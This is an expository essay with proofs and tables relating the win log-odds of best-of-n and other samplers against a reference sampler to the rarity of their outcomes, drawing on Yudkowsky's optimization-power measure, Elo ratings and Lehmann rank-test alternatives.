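# Win log-odds against a reference sampler and the rarity of a selected outcome

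## Scores, ranks, rarity and win probability

The highest-scoring of 99 random draws from a source beats a single fresh draw from the same source 99 times in 100, because each of the 100 draws is equally likely to have the highest score. Its odds of winning are 99 to 1, so its win log-odds are ln 99 ≈ 4.595.

The kept outcome is also rare among draws from the source. On average, about one draw in a hundred does as well or better, and the natural log of 100 is 4.605. The log of the odds is therefore close to the log of the rarity, and the two get closer as the odds grow from 99 to 999 or 999,999.

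Chess federations and people who rank chatbots turn win counts into ratings, while writers on optimization ask how improbable a result would be if nothing had aimed at it. If the two logarithms are nearly equal, a match result can stand in for a probability that would be hopeless to measure directly. The arithmetic behind the equality is short, and most of the difficulty is in specifying which rarity it concerns and working out what happens to it when the scores and judges are less tidy than the ones above.

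### The basic quantities

A *reference sampler*, or base, is a fixed probability distribution over outcomes, used as the standard of comparison. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the reference sampler is a language model answering a prompt and each outcome is one response. A *score* is a number given to each outcome, where higher is better. In that paper, a reward function supplies the score. The *best-of-n* sampler draws n outcomes from the reference sampler and returns the one with the highest score.

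We can define the other terms using an urn of ten balls, numbered 1 to 10. The reference sampler draws one ball, each with probability 1/10, and then puts it back. The number on the ball is its score.

The *rank* of an outcome, written r, is the share of the reference sampler's draws that score at least as high. For ball 9, those draws are balls 9 and 10, so r = 0.2. Ball 10 has rank 0.1 and ball 1 has rank 1, so a smaller rank means a better outcome. *Rarity* is minus the logarithm of the rank. Ball 9 has a rarity of −ln 0.2 = 1.609 nats using natural logarithms, or 2.32 bits using base 2. Ball 1 has a rarity of zero because every draw scores at least as high.

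The *win probability* w of one sampler against another is the chance that one draw from the first outscores one fresh draw from the second, with a tie counting as half a win. Suppose one player always presents ball 9 and the other draws from the urn. Ball 9 beats eight of the ten balls, ties with one and loses to one, so w = 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85. The *odds* are the ratio of wins to losses, w/(1 − w), here 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67 to 1. The *win log-odds* are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(w/(1 − w)), here about 1.735. This is close to the rarity of 1.609, and with only ten balls there is little reason to expect closer agreement.

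The logarithm of the odds is a more convenient scale than the win probability. It is zero for an even match and changes sign when the players swap places. It also shows differences between probabilities near certainty more clearly. An increase from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point, but it raises the odds from 99:1 to 999:1, and the log-odds rise by about as much as they do between an even match and odds of 10:1.

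Rank and win probability also both depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring every number in the urn changes none of the results above. Some people count this as a fault. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed measures, argues that achieving the second best of three outcomes should count for more if that outcome is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. Rank and win probability are the same in both cases. But this is also why it is possible to convert between them, since a measure that used margins of victory would need information that a rank does not contain.

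### Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power

The idea of using rarity to measure optimization owes much to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described it in *Measuring Optimization Power* in October 2008. His method needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure of the outcome space, which can be a plain count if the space is finite. In that case, the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divided by the total number of outcomes, gives the relative size of the target. The base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that fraction is the optimization power in bits. For example, the second best of eight outcomes has a target of 2/8, so it scores 2 bits.

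He takes a logarithm because the raw fractions become extremely small. In his example, someone could shuffle a book's letters a trillion times and still have almost no chance of getting a play to match Shakespeare's.

In the terms above, Yudkowsky's quantity is rarity in bits, and the plain count is equivalent to a reference sampler that treats all outcomes as equally likely. Other distributions can be used instead. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which describes what one would expect to happen without the action in question, so 2 bits means a default probability of 1/4 of doing at least this well. It also defines the power of an action as the average rarity of the outcomes it might lead to. The same definition of rarity covers continuous outcomes. Any exact number between 0 and 1 has probability zero under a uniform distribution, but as *Draft: Introduction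 to optimization* (2023) points out, the calculation uses the probability of all outcomes at least as good, so rarity is finite everywhere except at the single best point.

An outcome's rarity depends heavily on the reference sampler. If we add balls to the urn until half of all draws are a 9 or a 10, ball 9's rank becomes 0.5 and its rarity falls from 2.32 bits to 1 bit. Yudkowsky makes this point about human judgement. People in effect assign a high probability to solutions they find obvious, so those solutions may seem unremarkable to them even if they would look astonishing compared with random noise.

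In the discussion under the post, a reader called Toby raised a related case, comparing the task of outputting ten million bits with no two neighbours different to that of outputting ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Only two strings solve the first task, all ones and all zeros, so it requires 9,999,999 bits of optimization. The song requires fewer bits because far more strings qualify, yet a few lines of code solve the first task and nobody can say the same of the song. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone trying random strings against a black-box tester, and that it seems easy only because a short program for it comes to mind at once. The reply seems right, but it implies that the figure of 9,999,999 bits is relative to random strings. A reference sampler that wrote random short programs would produce all ones or all zeros fairly often.

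Some critics think the measure fails because it depends on the reference sampler. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that finding the right default distribution is nearly the whole problem of deciding what makes a task hard. Another worried that an agent's results become less surprising the more one knows about the agent, so that full knowledge would abolish optimization altogether. A third replied that the measure is of how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present. Learning about the optimizer does not change that. The taco objection does count against anyone who wants a single, absolute number for an agent's power, since a number of bits has no definite meaning unless a sampler is named. It is much weaker against someone who names a reference sampler in advance and claims only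 to measure distance from it.

Rarity doesn't measure value. *How to measure optimisation power*, a later post on the same question, gives the example of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter there gave a simpler case. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale that stops at 1, the first bit secures a value of at least 0.99, and the next hundred bits can add at most 0.01. High rarity also doesn't prove that something optimized the outcome. A reply to Yudkowsky's post compared the measure to a p-value, which likewise adds up the probability of everything at least as extreme as the observation. If any optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there was no optimizer, even though chance produces an outcome at least that good only once in 1,024 tries.

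### The cost of measuring a small rank

Rarity is hard to measure even when the reference sampler is settled. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody will be able to calculate it exactly for the vast majority of real problems, and offers it as an ideal standard. Brute-force estimation quickly becomes difficult as outcomes get rarer. If each draw clears a given threshold with probability q, the average number of draws needed to clear it is 1/q, as Beirami and colleagues note for a procedure that samples until a response is good enough. An outcome of rank one in a million, which is 19.9 bits, therefore takes about a million draws per hit.

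A single hit gives a poor estimate of an outcome's probability. The relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hits, so an estimate good to about 10% needs around a hundred hits. For a one-in-a-million outcome, that takes about a hundred million draws, and each additional bit of rarity doubles the number. At 40 bits, even a single hit takes about a trillion draws. When the outcomes are essays or engineering designs, counting hits becomes impractical long before that point.

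Comparing two samplers seems to take far less computation than estimating rarity by blind sampling. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained programs to play the board game Hex and had every pair play 1,024 matches. At full load, each graphics processor finished about a thousand matches per second, so one pairing took roughly a second. This didn't require estimating what share of all possible Hex players would have done as well. If a win rate determines a rarity, a second of play might replace an enormous amount of blind sampling. But in a direct match between very unequal players, the stronger player's losses are so rare that measuring their rate again takes many samples.

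### Odds, bits and Elo points

Match results are usually reported as ratings, which must be converted to win probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player i a positive strength $\pi_i$ and sets the probability that i beats j at $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$, so the odds that i wins are $\pi_i/\pi_j$. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024).

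Elo ratings, named after the chess player and physicist Arpad Elo, are the logarithms of these strengths on a different scale. If the players have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the usual formula today is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}.$$

*Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) shows that the Elo model is the Bradley–Terry model with strengths of $10^{R/400}$, where $R$ is a player's rating. A gap of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated player. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a benchmark that rates AI models by the artifacts they build, explicitly gives the same interpretation for its own ratings. One nat of win log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, Elo points.

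| Odds of winning | Win probability | Nats | Bits | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 0.693 | 1 | 120.4 |
| 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 2.303 | 3.32 | 400 |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 4.595 | 6.63 | 798.3 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | 13.816 | 19.93 | 2,400 |

The 400 is a convention. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) calls the scaling arbitrary and notes that Elo's 1978 book used a Gaussian curve instead of the formula above. Under a Gaussian curve, a rating gap is not a fixed multiple of the log-odds, so the table does not apply.

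The zero point is also arbitrary. Jones notes that adding the same constant to every rating leaves all the predictions unchanged, and he fixes his own scale by giving perfect play a rating of zero. So a rating of 2,400 corresponds to a rarity only once the reference sampler is rated on the same scale, because the rarity depends on the gap between the two ratings.

### What the 99-to-1 figure assumes

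The opening example assumed that the same score was used to pick the best of the 99 draws and to decide its match against the fresh one. It also assumed that the draws were independent and that there were no ties, so the hundred draws had a single best.

Beirami and colleagues set up their analysis of best-of-n in much the same way. Their draws are independent, the same reward function selects the response and decides whether it wins, and they assume that no two distinct responses earn the same reward. Any of these conditions can fail in other settings. A designer who makes 99 attempts at a bridge will probably base later attempts on earlier ones, so the attempts aren't independent. A reward model may choose the response while a human judges it. The urn produces ties whenever the same ball comes up twice.

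## Why the best of n draws has odds of n to 1

When all of those conditions hold, the best of n draws beats one fresh draw with probability n/(n + 1), so its odds are exactly n to 1. We can prove this by counting, which needs almost no mathematics, or by integration, which also describes how good the kept draw is likely to be.

### The counting proof

Suppose a player takes n draws and keeps the best, and an opponent takes one. The player loses only if the opponent's draw outscores all n of the player's draws, making it the highest of the n + 1. This requires using the same score to pick the player's draw and to decide the match. With different scores, the opponent could win without having the highest draw on either.

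There are no ties, so exactly one of the n + 1 draws is the highest. Each draw is equally likely to be the highest, because they all came from the same reference sampler and the opponent's draw differs from the rest only in its label. This is the symmetry assumption. The n + 1 probabilities add up to 1, so each is 1/(n + 1). The opponent therefore wins with probability 1/(n + 1), and the player wins with probability n/(n + 1).

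When n = 2, the player draws A and B, and the opponent draws C. The three scores can fall in six equally likely orders. C has the highest score in two of them, and the player wins in the other four, so the player's odds are 4 to 2, or 2 to 1.

Independence guarantees the symmetry, but the proof requires only exchangeability, a weaker condition under which reordering the draws does not change their joint distribution. Van Zwet (2012), in *Erich Lehmann on rank methods*, makes the same point about statistical tests that use only the ranks of the data.

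The opponent's draw beats all n of the player's draws with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 1 in 11 for ten draws. It has a 1/2 chance of beating each one, but the comparisons aren't independent, because the same opposing draw appears in all of them. Multiplying as if they were independent gives (1/2)ⁿ, or 1 in 1,024 for ten draws, which is far too low. A draw that has already beaten nine others is probably very good, and it beats the tenth with probability 10/11. Multiplying the correct chances gives 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11, and nearly everything cancels to leave 1/11.

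### The integral proof

The integral proof starts by replacing each score with its *quantile* u, the share of the reference sampler's draws that score lower. A score higher than those of 90% of draws has u = 0.9. Without ties, the quantile is 1 − r, where r is the rank, so the best outcomes have quantiles near 1.

If the scores have a continuous distribution, and therefore no ties, the quantile of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1. For example, 90% of draws have a quantile below 0.9. In the urn of ten balls, quantiles can take only ten values, so the uniform distribution is only an approximation.

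The best of n draws has a quantile below u exactly when all n draws do. For independent draws, the probability of this is uⁿ, a formula that Beirami and colleagues also use to derive the distribution of best-of-n. For example, the best of ten draws falls below the 90th percentile with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Differentiating uⁿ gives n uⁿ⁻¹, the density of the best draw's quantile. The integral proof needs a stronger assumption than the counting proof, because multiplying the probabilities requires independence and not just symmetry.

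A kept draw with quantile u beats a fresh, independent draw with probability u. That follows from the definition of a quantile, as long as the score that selected the draw also decides the match. Averaging over the possible values of u gives

$$w = \int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, obtain the result as a special case of something broader. They consider samplers that reweight the reference sampler's outcomes by an increasing function f of the quantile, and show that any such sampler wins with probability

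$$w = \frac{\int_0^1 u f(u)\,du}{\int_0^1 f(u)\,du}.$$

A constant f leaves the reference sampler unchanged and gives a win probability of 1/2, while f(u) = n uⁿ⁻¹ gives n/(n + 1). The integral proof therefore adapts easily to other ways of favoring good outcomes. The counting proof does not, but it still works for some kinds of dependent draws.

### Why the shape of the score distribution drops out

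Neither proof depends on how the scores are distributed. For example, suppose we keep the best of 99 draws from each of three sources. The first produces scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second produces exponentially distributed scores, which become steadily rarer as they increase. The third produces very heavy-tailed scores, which exceed any value s above 1 with probability 1/s.

| Score distribution | Median fresh draw | Median best of 99 | Ratio | Win probability |
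|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.993 | 2.0 | 99% |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 0.69 | 4.97 | 7.2 | 99% |
| Heavy tail, 1/s | 2.00 | 143 | 72 | 99% |

The typical kept draw is twice as large as the typical fresh draw in the first case and 72 times as large in the third, but the win probability is the same. Stretching the score scale can turn any of these sources into any other, and it doesn't change which of two scores is higher.

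Any strictly increasing transformation of the score leaves the result unchanged, as squaring the numbers in the urn did. Rounding scores to the nearest whole number can change the result, because it can create ties between different scores.

Gui and colleagues treat this invariance as a reason to prefer win rates. When people say only which of two responses they prefer, their answers determine a reward function only up to an increasing transformation. The average reward, unlike the win rate, depends on which version of the function is used. They concede that the win rate is the wrong measure where rewards have a meaningful absolute scale. If the heavy-tailed scores in the table were sums of money, most people would care a great deal about the difference between 2 and 143.

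### Best of m against best of n

The counting proof needs almost no change if both players get several draws. Suppose one keeps the best of m and the other keeps the best of n. The highest of the m + n draws is equally likely to be any of them, and it belongs to the first player with probability

$$w = \frac{m}{m+n}.$$

The best of m draws has odds of m to n against the best of n other draws from the same sampler. If the best of the m draws has quantile u, it beats the best of the n draws with probability uⁿ. The density of u is m uᵐ⁻¹, so the overall probability of winning is the integral of m uᵐ⁻¹ · uⁿ from 0 to 1, which is m/(m + n).

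This is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula with strengths m and n. In most applications, the strengths are estimated from match results, and the model may fit badly. Gui and colleagues remark that it isn't obvious when the model is correct for human preferences between responses. For best-of-m against best-of-n, nothing has to be fitted, because each player's strength is its number of draws. When researchers apply the model to preferences, they usually imagine that the two responses are fixed and the randomness comes from a judge who sometimes picks the worse one. Here the judge never errs, and the randomness comes entirely from the draws.

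If we set the reference sampler's Elo rating to zero, best-of-n has a rating of 400 log₁₀ n. The table gives the result against one fresh draw.

| n | Win probability | Log-odds (nats) | Log-odds (bits) | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.693 | 1 | 120.4 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 2.303 | 3.32 | 400 |
| 100 | 99.01% | 4.605 | 6.64 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 99.90% | 6.908 | 9.97 | 1,200 |

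Increasing the number of draws from 100 to 1,000 raises the rating by the same amount as increasing it from 1 to 10, but takes 900 extra draws instead of nine.

Jones uses this arithmetic as a toy model of competition between game-playing programs. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's computing power wins two thirds of the time, however much the two have. Jones includes the model because his own Hex programs showed a very similar pattern, and he credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with pointing it out to him.

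We can also see directly why the logarithm of n is the natural rating. Since any increasing transformation of the score is allowed, we are free to choose a scale on which a reference draw falls below s with probability exp(−e⁻ˢ). This is the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model extreme values such as the highest flood in a year. The best of n draws falls below s with probability

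$$\left(e^{-e^{-s}}\right)^n = e^{-n e^{-s}} = e^{-e^{-(s-\ln n)}}.$$

On this scale, the best of n draws follows the original distribution shifted up by ln n. Keeping the best of ten draws therefore gives the same distribution as adding ln 10, or about 2.303, to the score of every draw.

### Exponents that are not whole numbers

The integral also works when n is not a whole number. If a sampler's quantile falls below u with probability uᵃ, where a is any positive number, the sampler beats a reference draw with probability a/(a + 1). It beats a sampler with exponent b with probability a/(a + b). Against the reference, an exponent of 1.5 gives a win probability of 60%, and an exponent of 1/2 gives 1/3, so that sampler is worse than the reference. Every possible odds ratio has a matching exponent. A sampler that wins 70% of its matches against the reference has odds of 7 to 3, so it does as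 well as the best of 2.33 draws.

We can't take 2.33 draws, but Beirami and colleagues extend best-of-n to real exponents of 1 or more. They comment that it may not be immediately clear how to sample from the result. Randomizing the number of draws doesn't work. If we toss a fair coin to choose between a single draw and the best of two, the win probability is the average of 1/2 and 2/3, or 58.3%, but an exponent of 1.5 requires 60%. If we know each draw's quantile u, we can instead take a draw and keep it with probability uᵃ⁻¹, where a is the exponent, and start again if we reject it. For an exponent of 1.5, we would keep a draw at the 81st percentile 90% of the time and one at the 25th percentile half the time.

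The fractional exponents are useful even to people who never sample from them. Beirami and colleagues use them to derive bounds, and mention that researchers use them when training a model to imitate best-of-n without the extra draws.

### Statements of the result

In recent work on language models, Gui and colleagues prove that the win rate equals n/(n + 1), assuming that rewards are continuous and no two responses have the same reward. Beirami and colleagues give the counting argument informally, describing best-of-n as having "n-to-1 chances", and then prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound. The win rate can be lower because a real model can produce the same response twice, and ties reduce it.

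The mathematics is much older than either paper. If F(x) is the probability that a reference draw scores at most x, then the best of n draws has the distribution function F(x)ⁿ. Statisticians associate this power relationship between distribution functions with Lehmann's *The Power of Rank Tests* (1953). Lehmann was studying tests of whether two samples come from the same distribution, particularly the one Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945.

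Wilcoxon's test pools two samples, ranks all the values from lowest to highest, and adds up the ranks of one sample. Van Zwet shows that this sum is a constant plus that sample's number of wins when each of its members is compared with each member of the other sample and the larger value wins.

Lehmann wanted to know the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. To calculate it, he had to specify the difference. The obvious choice, shifting one distribution by a fixed amount, makes the calculation very hard and the answer dependent on the distribution's shape. According to van Zwet, Lehmann argued that since people usually have only a vague idea of which differences are plausible, they might as well choose a mathematically convenient one. He suggested making the second distribution function a fixed function K of the first, F. Replacing every observation x by F(x) leaves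 the order unchanged, so F disappears from the problem, just as the shape of the score distribution did earlier. Van Zwet gives K(v) = vᵃ with a greater than 1 as an obvious example, and says the calculation is easiest when a is a whole number. In that case, the second sample consists of best-of-a draws from F.

Knaub's *On the Lehmann Power Analysis for the Wilcoxon Rank Sum Test* later gave tables for a version of Lehmann's alternative in which a member of one population exceeds a member of the other with probability 2/3, as it does when the exponent is 2. Knaub had used the method to compare a handful of live missile firings with a larger number of simulated ones. The tables show that odds of 2 to 1 are hard to detect in a small sample. With ten observations from each population and a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the test detects the difference only 36% of the time, rising to 74% with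 thirty from each.

Knaub illustrates the 2/3 figure with two normal distributions whose means are 0.61 standard deviations apart. The higher one does win 2/3 of the time, but it isn't the distribution of the best of two draws from the lower one. The best of two normal draws is on average only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and its standard deviation is about 17% smaller than a single draw's. An exponent determines the odds, but different distributions can have the same odds, so a sampler that wins two matches in three need not otherwise resemble best-of-2.

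Lehmann's form is still in use. *Multi-sample rank tests for location against Lehmann-type alternatives* (2025) extends it to comparisons among several samples, and Gönen and Heller's *Lehmann Family of ROC Curves* (2010) applies it to medical markers that predict whether a patient has a condition. The usual summary of such a marker is the area under its ROC curve. This area is also a win probability, since it equals the probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it.

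Survival analysis uses the same idea, with the earliest draw in place of the highest. Peto's *Rank tests of maximal power against Lehmann-type alternatives* compares two groups whose death rates have a constant ratio. If that ratio is 3, the time of death in the higher-risk group has the same distribution as the earliest of three draws from the other group. The counting proof then gives odds of 3 to 1 that a member of the higher-risk group dies before a member of the other group.

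## The rank of an outcome and the average rank of a sampler

The best of n draws has win odds of exactly n to 1, but its rarity varies from run to run because each run keeps a different outcome. To compare the log-odds with rarity, we have to summarize these rarities with one number. The choice of summary makes a difference of about half a nat for best-of-n, but the difference can be arbitrarily large for other samplers.

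### A single fixed outcome

The simplest case is a player who presents the same outcome in every match. Suppose that the outcome has rank r and that there are no ties. By the definition of rank, a fresh draw beats it with probability r, so it wins with probability 1 − r. Its odds are (1 − r)/r, and its log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{1-r}{r} = -\ln r + \ln(1-r).$$

The first term on the right is the rarity. The second is a negative correction, which is close to −r when r is small.

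| Rank | Odds | Log-odds (nats) | Rarity (nats) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 to 9 | −2.197 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 2.197 | 2.303 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 99 to 1 | 4.595 | 4.605 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 999 to 1 | 6.907 | 6.908 | 0.001 |

The odds are wins divided by losses, and the rank is losses divided by all matches, so odds of 99 to 1 correspond to a rank of one in a hundred. To convert the odds to rarity exactly, we add 1 before taking the logarithm, which gives ln(1 + odds). An even match has odds of 1, so its rarity is ln 2, or 0.693, as in the second row.

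The two scales differ greatly for poor outcomes. Rarity can't fall below zero, so outcomes of rank 0.9 and 0.99 have almost the same rarity, 0.105 and 0.010 nats. Their win odds are much further apart, at 1 to 9 and about 1 to 99. Log-odds are therefore the better measure of how much worse than chance something does.

### From ranks to win probability

Most samplers return different outcomes on different runs. If a run returns an outcome of rank R, that outcome beats a fresh draw with probability 1 − R. Averaging over runs gives the sampler's win probability,

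$$w = 1 - \bar r,$$

where $\bar r$ is the *mean rank*, the average rank of the outcomes that the sampler returns. Beirami and colleagues prove this as a lemma about "calibrated reward", which is the quantile when no scores tie. It holds for any sampler, however it finds its outcomes, as long as the opponent's draw is independent of them. In fact the mean rank is just the probability of losing, since it is the chance that a fresh draw does at least as well.

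The odds are then $(1-\bar r)/\bar r$, the formula for a fixed outcome with the mean rank $\bar r$ in place of $r$. Log-odds match the log of a rank in the sense that, if we average the ranks before taking the logarithm, $-\ln \bar r = \ln(1 + \text{odds})$ exactly.

Best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1), so its mean rank is 1/(n + 1). Its win log-odds are ln n, and the negative log of its mean rank is ln(n + 1).

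A sampler's odds of winning the match depend only on its mean rank. A sampler that alternates between outcomes of rank 0.1% and rank 1.9% has a mean rank of 1%, so its odds are also 99 to 1. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) works out the case of a sampler that draws only from the top 1/M of the reference distribution. A fresh draw from the reference misses that top group with probability 1 − 1/M and loses. If it lands in the group, the match is even, so the sampler wins with probability 1 − 1/(2M). The mean rank gives the same answer more quickly, because ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1/M average 1/(2M). With M = 50, the odds are again 99 to 1.

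### Median and expected rarity

We could instead take logarithms first and average afterwards, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* does for the power of an action. A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the same definition, using a puzzle with eight states as an example. One solver sometimes reaches the best state, worth 3 bits, and sometimes the second best, worth 2. If three runs produce one 3-bit result and two 2-bit ones, the average is 7/3, or 2.33 bits. But the solver may have been unlucky, and its long-run average could be nearly 3. The commenter therefore uses "optimization power" only for the average over the solver's true outcome probabilities, and calls the figure for a particular run the "optimization pressure exerted".

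Averaging the ranks before taking the logarithm gives a slightly different answer. The ranks 1/8, 2/8 and 2/8 have a mean of 5/24, and the base-2 logarithm of 24/5 is 2.26 bits.

The difference is larger for best-of-n, where the ranks vary more. The kept draw has a rank above r with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so its median rank is 1 − 2^(−1/n), or roughly 0.693/n when n is large. The median rarity is therefore about −ln(0.693/n) = ln n + 0.367.

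The expected rarity takes one more step. The rank of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1, so its rarity exceeds s with probability e⁻ˢ. This is the exponential distribution with mean 1, which also describes the lifetime of a light bulb that is no more likely to fail when old than when new. The kept draw has the largest of n such rarities. Its expected rarity is therefore the average time until the last of n bulbs burns out. While k bulbs are still burning, the average wait for the next failure is 1/k, so the total is

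$$H_n = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n.$$

This is the nth *harmonic number*, and for large n it is close to ln n + 0.577.

| n | Log-odds, ln n | Minus log of mean rank, ln(n + 1) | Median rarity | Expected rarity, Hₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.303 | 2.398 | 2.704 | 2.929 |
| 100 | 4.605 | 4.615 | 4.975 | 5.187 |
| 1,000 | 6.908 | 6.909 | 7.275 | 7.485 |

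For the best of 100, the mean rank is 1 in 101 and the median rank is about 1 in 145. The expected rarity equals that of a fixed outcome ranked about 1 in 179. The difference of 0.577 nats between the log-odds and the expected rarity is about 100 Elo points.

The choice matters much less for comparisons between values of n. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 adds between 2.29 and 2.30 nats in every column. Any of the four can be used to measure how much better one best-of-n sampler is than another, but anyone reporting how improbable the outcomes are has to specify which one they used.

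As the table's first row shows, a single draw has an expected rarity of 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, even though nothing has optimized it. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed removing this baseline by subtracting from a sampler's expected rarity the average rarity its outcomes would have if the sampler itself were the reference. Without ties, that average is always 1 nat, so the best of 100 would score 4.187 nats instead of 5.187. Its log-odds, 4.605 nats, lie between the two.

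All of these are properties of the sampler and are a poor guide to any one outcome. The rarity of the best of 100 has a standard deviation of about 1.28 nats and lies between 3.5 and 7.6 nats in 90% of runs. In 36.6% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰), the best of 100 draws isn't in the top 1% of the sampler's distribution.

Harmonic numbers can also be used to estimate the rarity of a fixed outcome. Suppose it takes M draws from the reference sampler to get one that does at least as well as the outcome. The obvious estimate of the rarity is ln M, but for a rare outcome it is too low by about 0.577 nats on average. Beirami and colleagues show that the harmonic number $H_{M-1}$ averages exactly −ln r, where r is the chance of success on each draw. They present it as a way to estimate KL divergence, which equals −ln r for redrawing until success. This estimate is unbiased but takes as many draws as ln M, and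 for a rare outcome a single estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 nats.

### A lower bound on expected rarity

In each row of the table, the log-odds are the smallest number and the expected rarity is the largest. The log-odds are below the expected rarity for every sampler, as long as there are no ties. If R is the rank of the returned outcome and E denotes the average over runs, then

$$\ln\frac{1-\bar r}{\bar r} \;<\; -\ln \bar r \;\le\; E[-\ln R].$$

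The first inequality holds because the log-odds equal $-\ln\bar r$ plus $\ln(1-\bar r)$, and the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. The second is a case of Jensen's inequality, and we can prove it by drawing a tangent. The curve −ln x bends upwards, so it never goes below its tangent line at $\bar r$. For every possible rank R,

$$-\ln R \;\ge\; -\ln\bar r - \frac{R-\bar r}{\bar r}.$$

The average of R is $\bar r$, so the last term averages to zero and leaves the inequality we wanted. The two sides are equal only if the sampler always returns outcomes of the same rank.

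A win rate therefore gives a minimum for the average number of bits in Yudkowsky's sense. A sampler that wins 90% of its matches against the reference has an expected rarity of at least ln 10, or 3.32 bits, and one that wins 99% has at least 6.64 bits. We can calculate this minimum without knowing how the sampler works or looking at its outcomes. The condition about ties matters because half credit for ties can raise the win probability above 1 − r. This happened with ball 9 in the urn of ten, which had log-odds of 1.735 but a rarity of only 1.609.

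The log-odds can exceed the median rarity, but by less than ln 2 nats, which is one bit. At least half of the returned outcomes have a rank at or above the median, so the mean rank is at least half the median rank. Suppose a sampler returns an outcome of rank 2% in 51% of runs and one with a rank near 0 in the rest. Its mean rank is about 1.02% and its log-odds are 4.575, while its median rarity is 3.912.

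### Occasional failures

The log-odds can, however, fall any distance below the expected rarity. Consider a sampler that returns an outcome of rank one in a million 99% of the time and the worst possible outcome the other 1%. The failures have rank 1, so they contribute 0.01 to the mean rank, and the successes contribute almost nothing. The odds are therefore 99 to 1. If the successes improved to one in a trillion, the expected rarity would double from 13.7 to 27.4 nats, and the odds would still be 99 to 1.

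A sampler that always returns an outcome of rank 1% has the same odds. The table compares these two samplers with two others whose mean rank is also 1%.

| Sampler | Log-odds | Median rarity | Expected rarity | Wins against best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rank 1% | 4.595 | 4.605 | 4.605 | 36.6% |
| Any draw from the top 2% | 4.595 | 4.605 | 4.912 | 43.1% |
| Best of 99 | 4.595 | 4.965 | 5.177 | 49.7% |
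| One in a million, with 1% failures | 4.595 | 13.816 | 13.677 | 99.0% |

Although a match against one fresh draw can't distinguish these samplers, a match against the best of several can. An outcome of rank R beats the best of k fresh draws with probability (1 − R)ᵏ. When k = 100, an outcome of rank 1% usually loses, while one of rank one in a million almost always wins. The win rates for every k would together determine the distribution of a sampler's ranks, but in practice nobody can measure enough of them precisely enough to recover it in detail.

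If a sampler returns the worst outcome in a fraction f of runs, its odds can't exceed (1 − f)/f. For example, a chess program that plays perfectly but crashes and forfeits one game in a hundred can't be rated more than 798 Elo points above the reference player based on their games against each other, however weak the reference player is. Milder failures allow higher odds. If the 1% of failures are ordinary samples from the reference sampler, with an average rank of 1/2, the limit is 199 to 1. If they have rank 10%, the limit is 999 to 1.

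The asymmetry arises because rank can't go below zero, so an excellent outcome can lower the mean rank only slightly, while a terrible one can raise it a lot. Expected rarity has the opposite weakness, because rarity has no upper limit. Suppose a sampler returns an ordinary draw 99% of the time and an outcome with a rarity of 1,000 nats the other 1%. Its expected rarity is 10.99 nats, more than twice that of the best of 100, but it beats a fresh draw only 50.5% of the time. It seems odd to call this sampler a powerful optimizer unless the rare successes are what matter.

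There may be no ideal measure that avoids both problems. *Optimisation Measures*, a follow-up to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, lists desirable properties for a measure of optimization and shows that no measure can have all of them. The paper presents this as evidence against the hope of a theory of optimization modelled on Shannon's theory of information.

How much weight failures should get depends largely on whether someone can see the score before using the outcome. A surgeon who fails badly in one operation in a hundred can't discard the failures, so a measure that gives them a lot of weight seems appropriate. Someone searching for a good design can run the sampler again and keep the better outcome. With two runs, the one-in-a-million sampler's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, and its odds rise from 99:1 to about 9,900:1. A second run doesn't improve the result of the sampler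 that always returns an outcome of rank 1%.

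## Other selection rules and KL divergence

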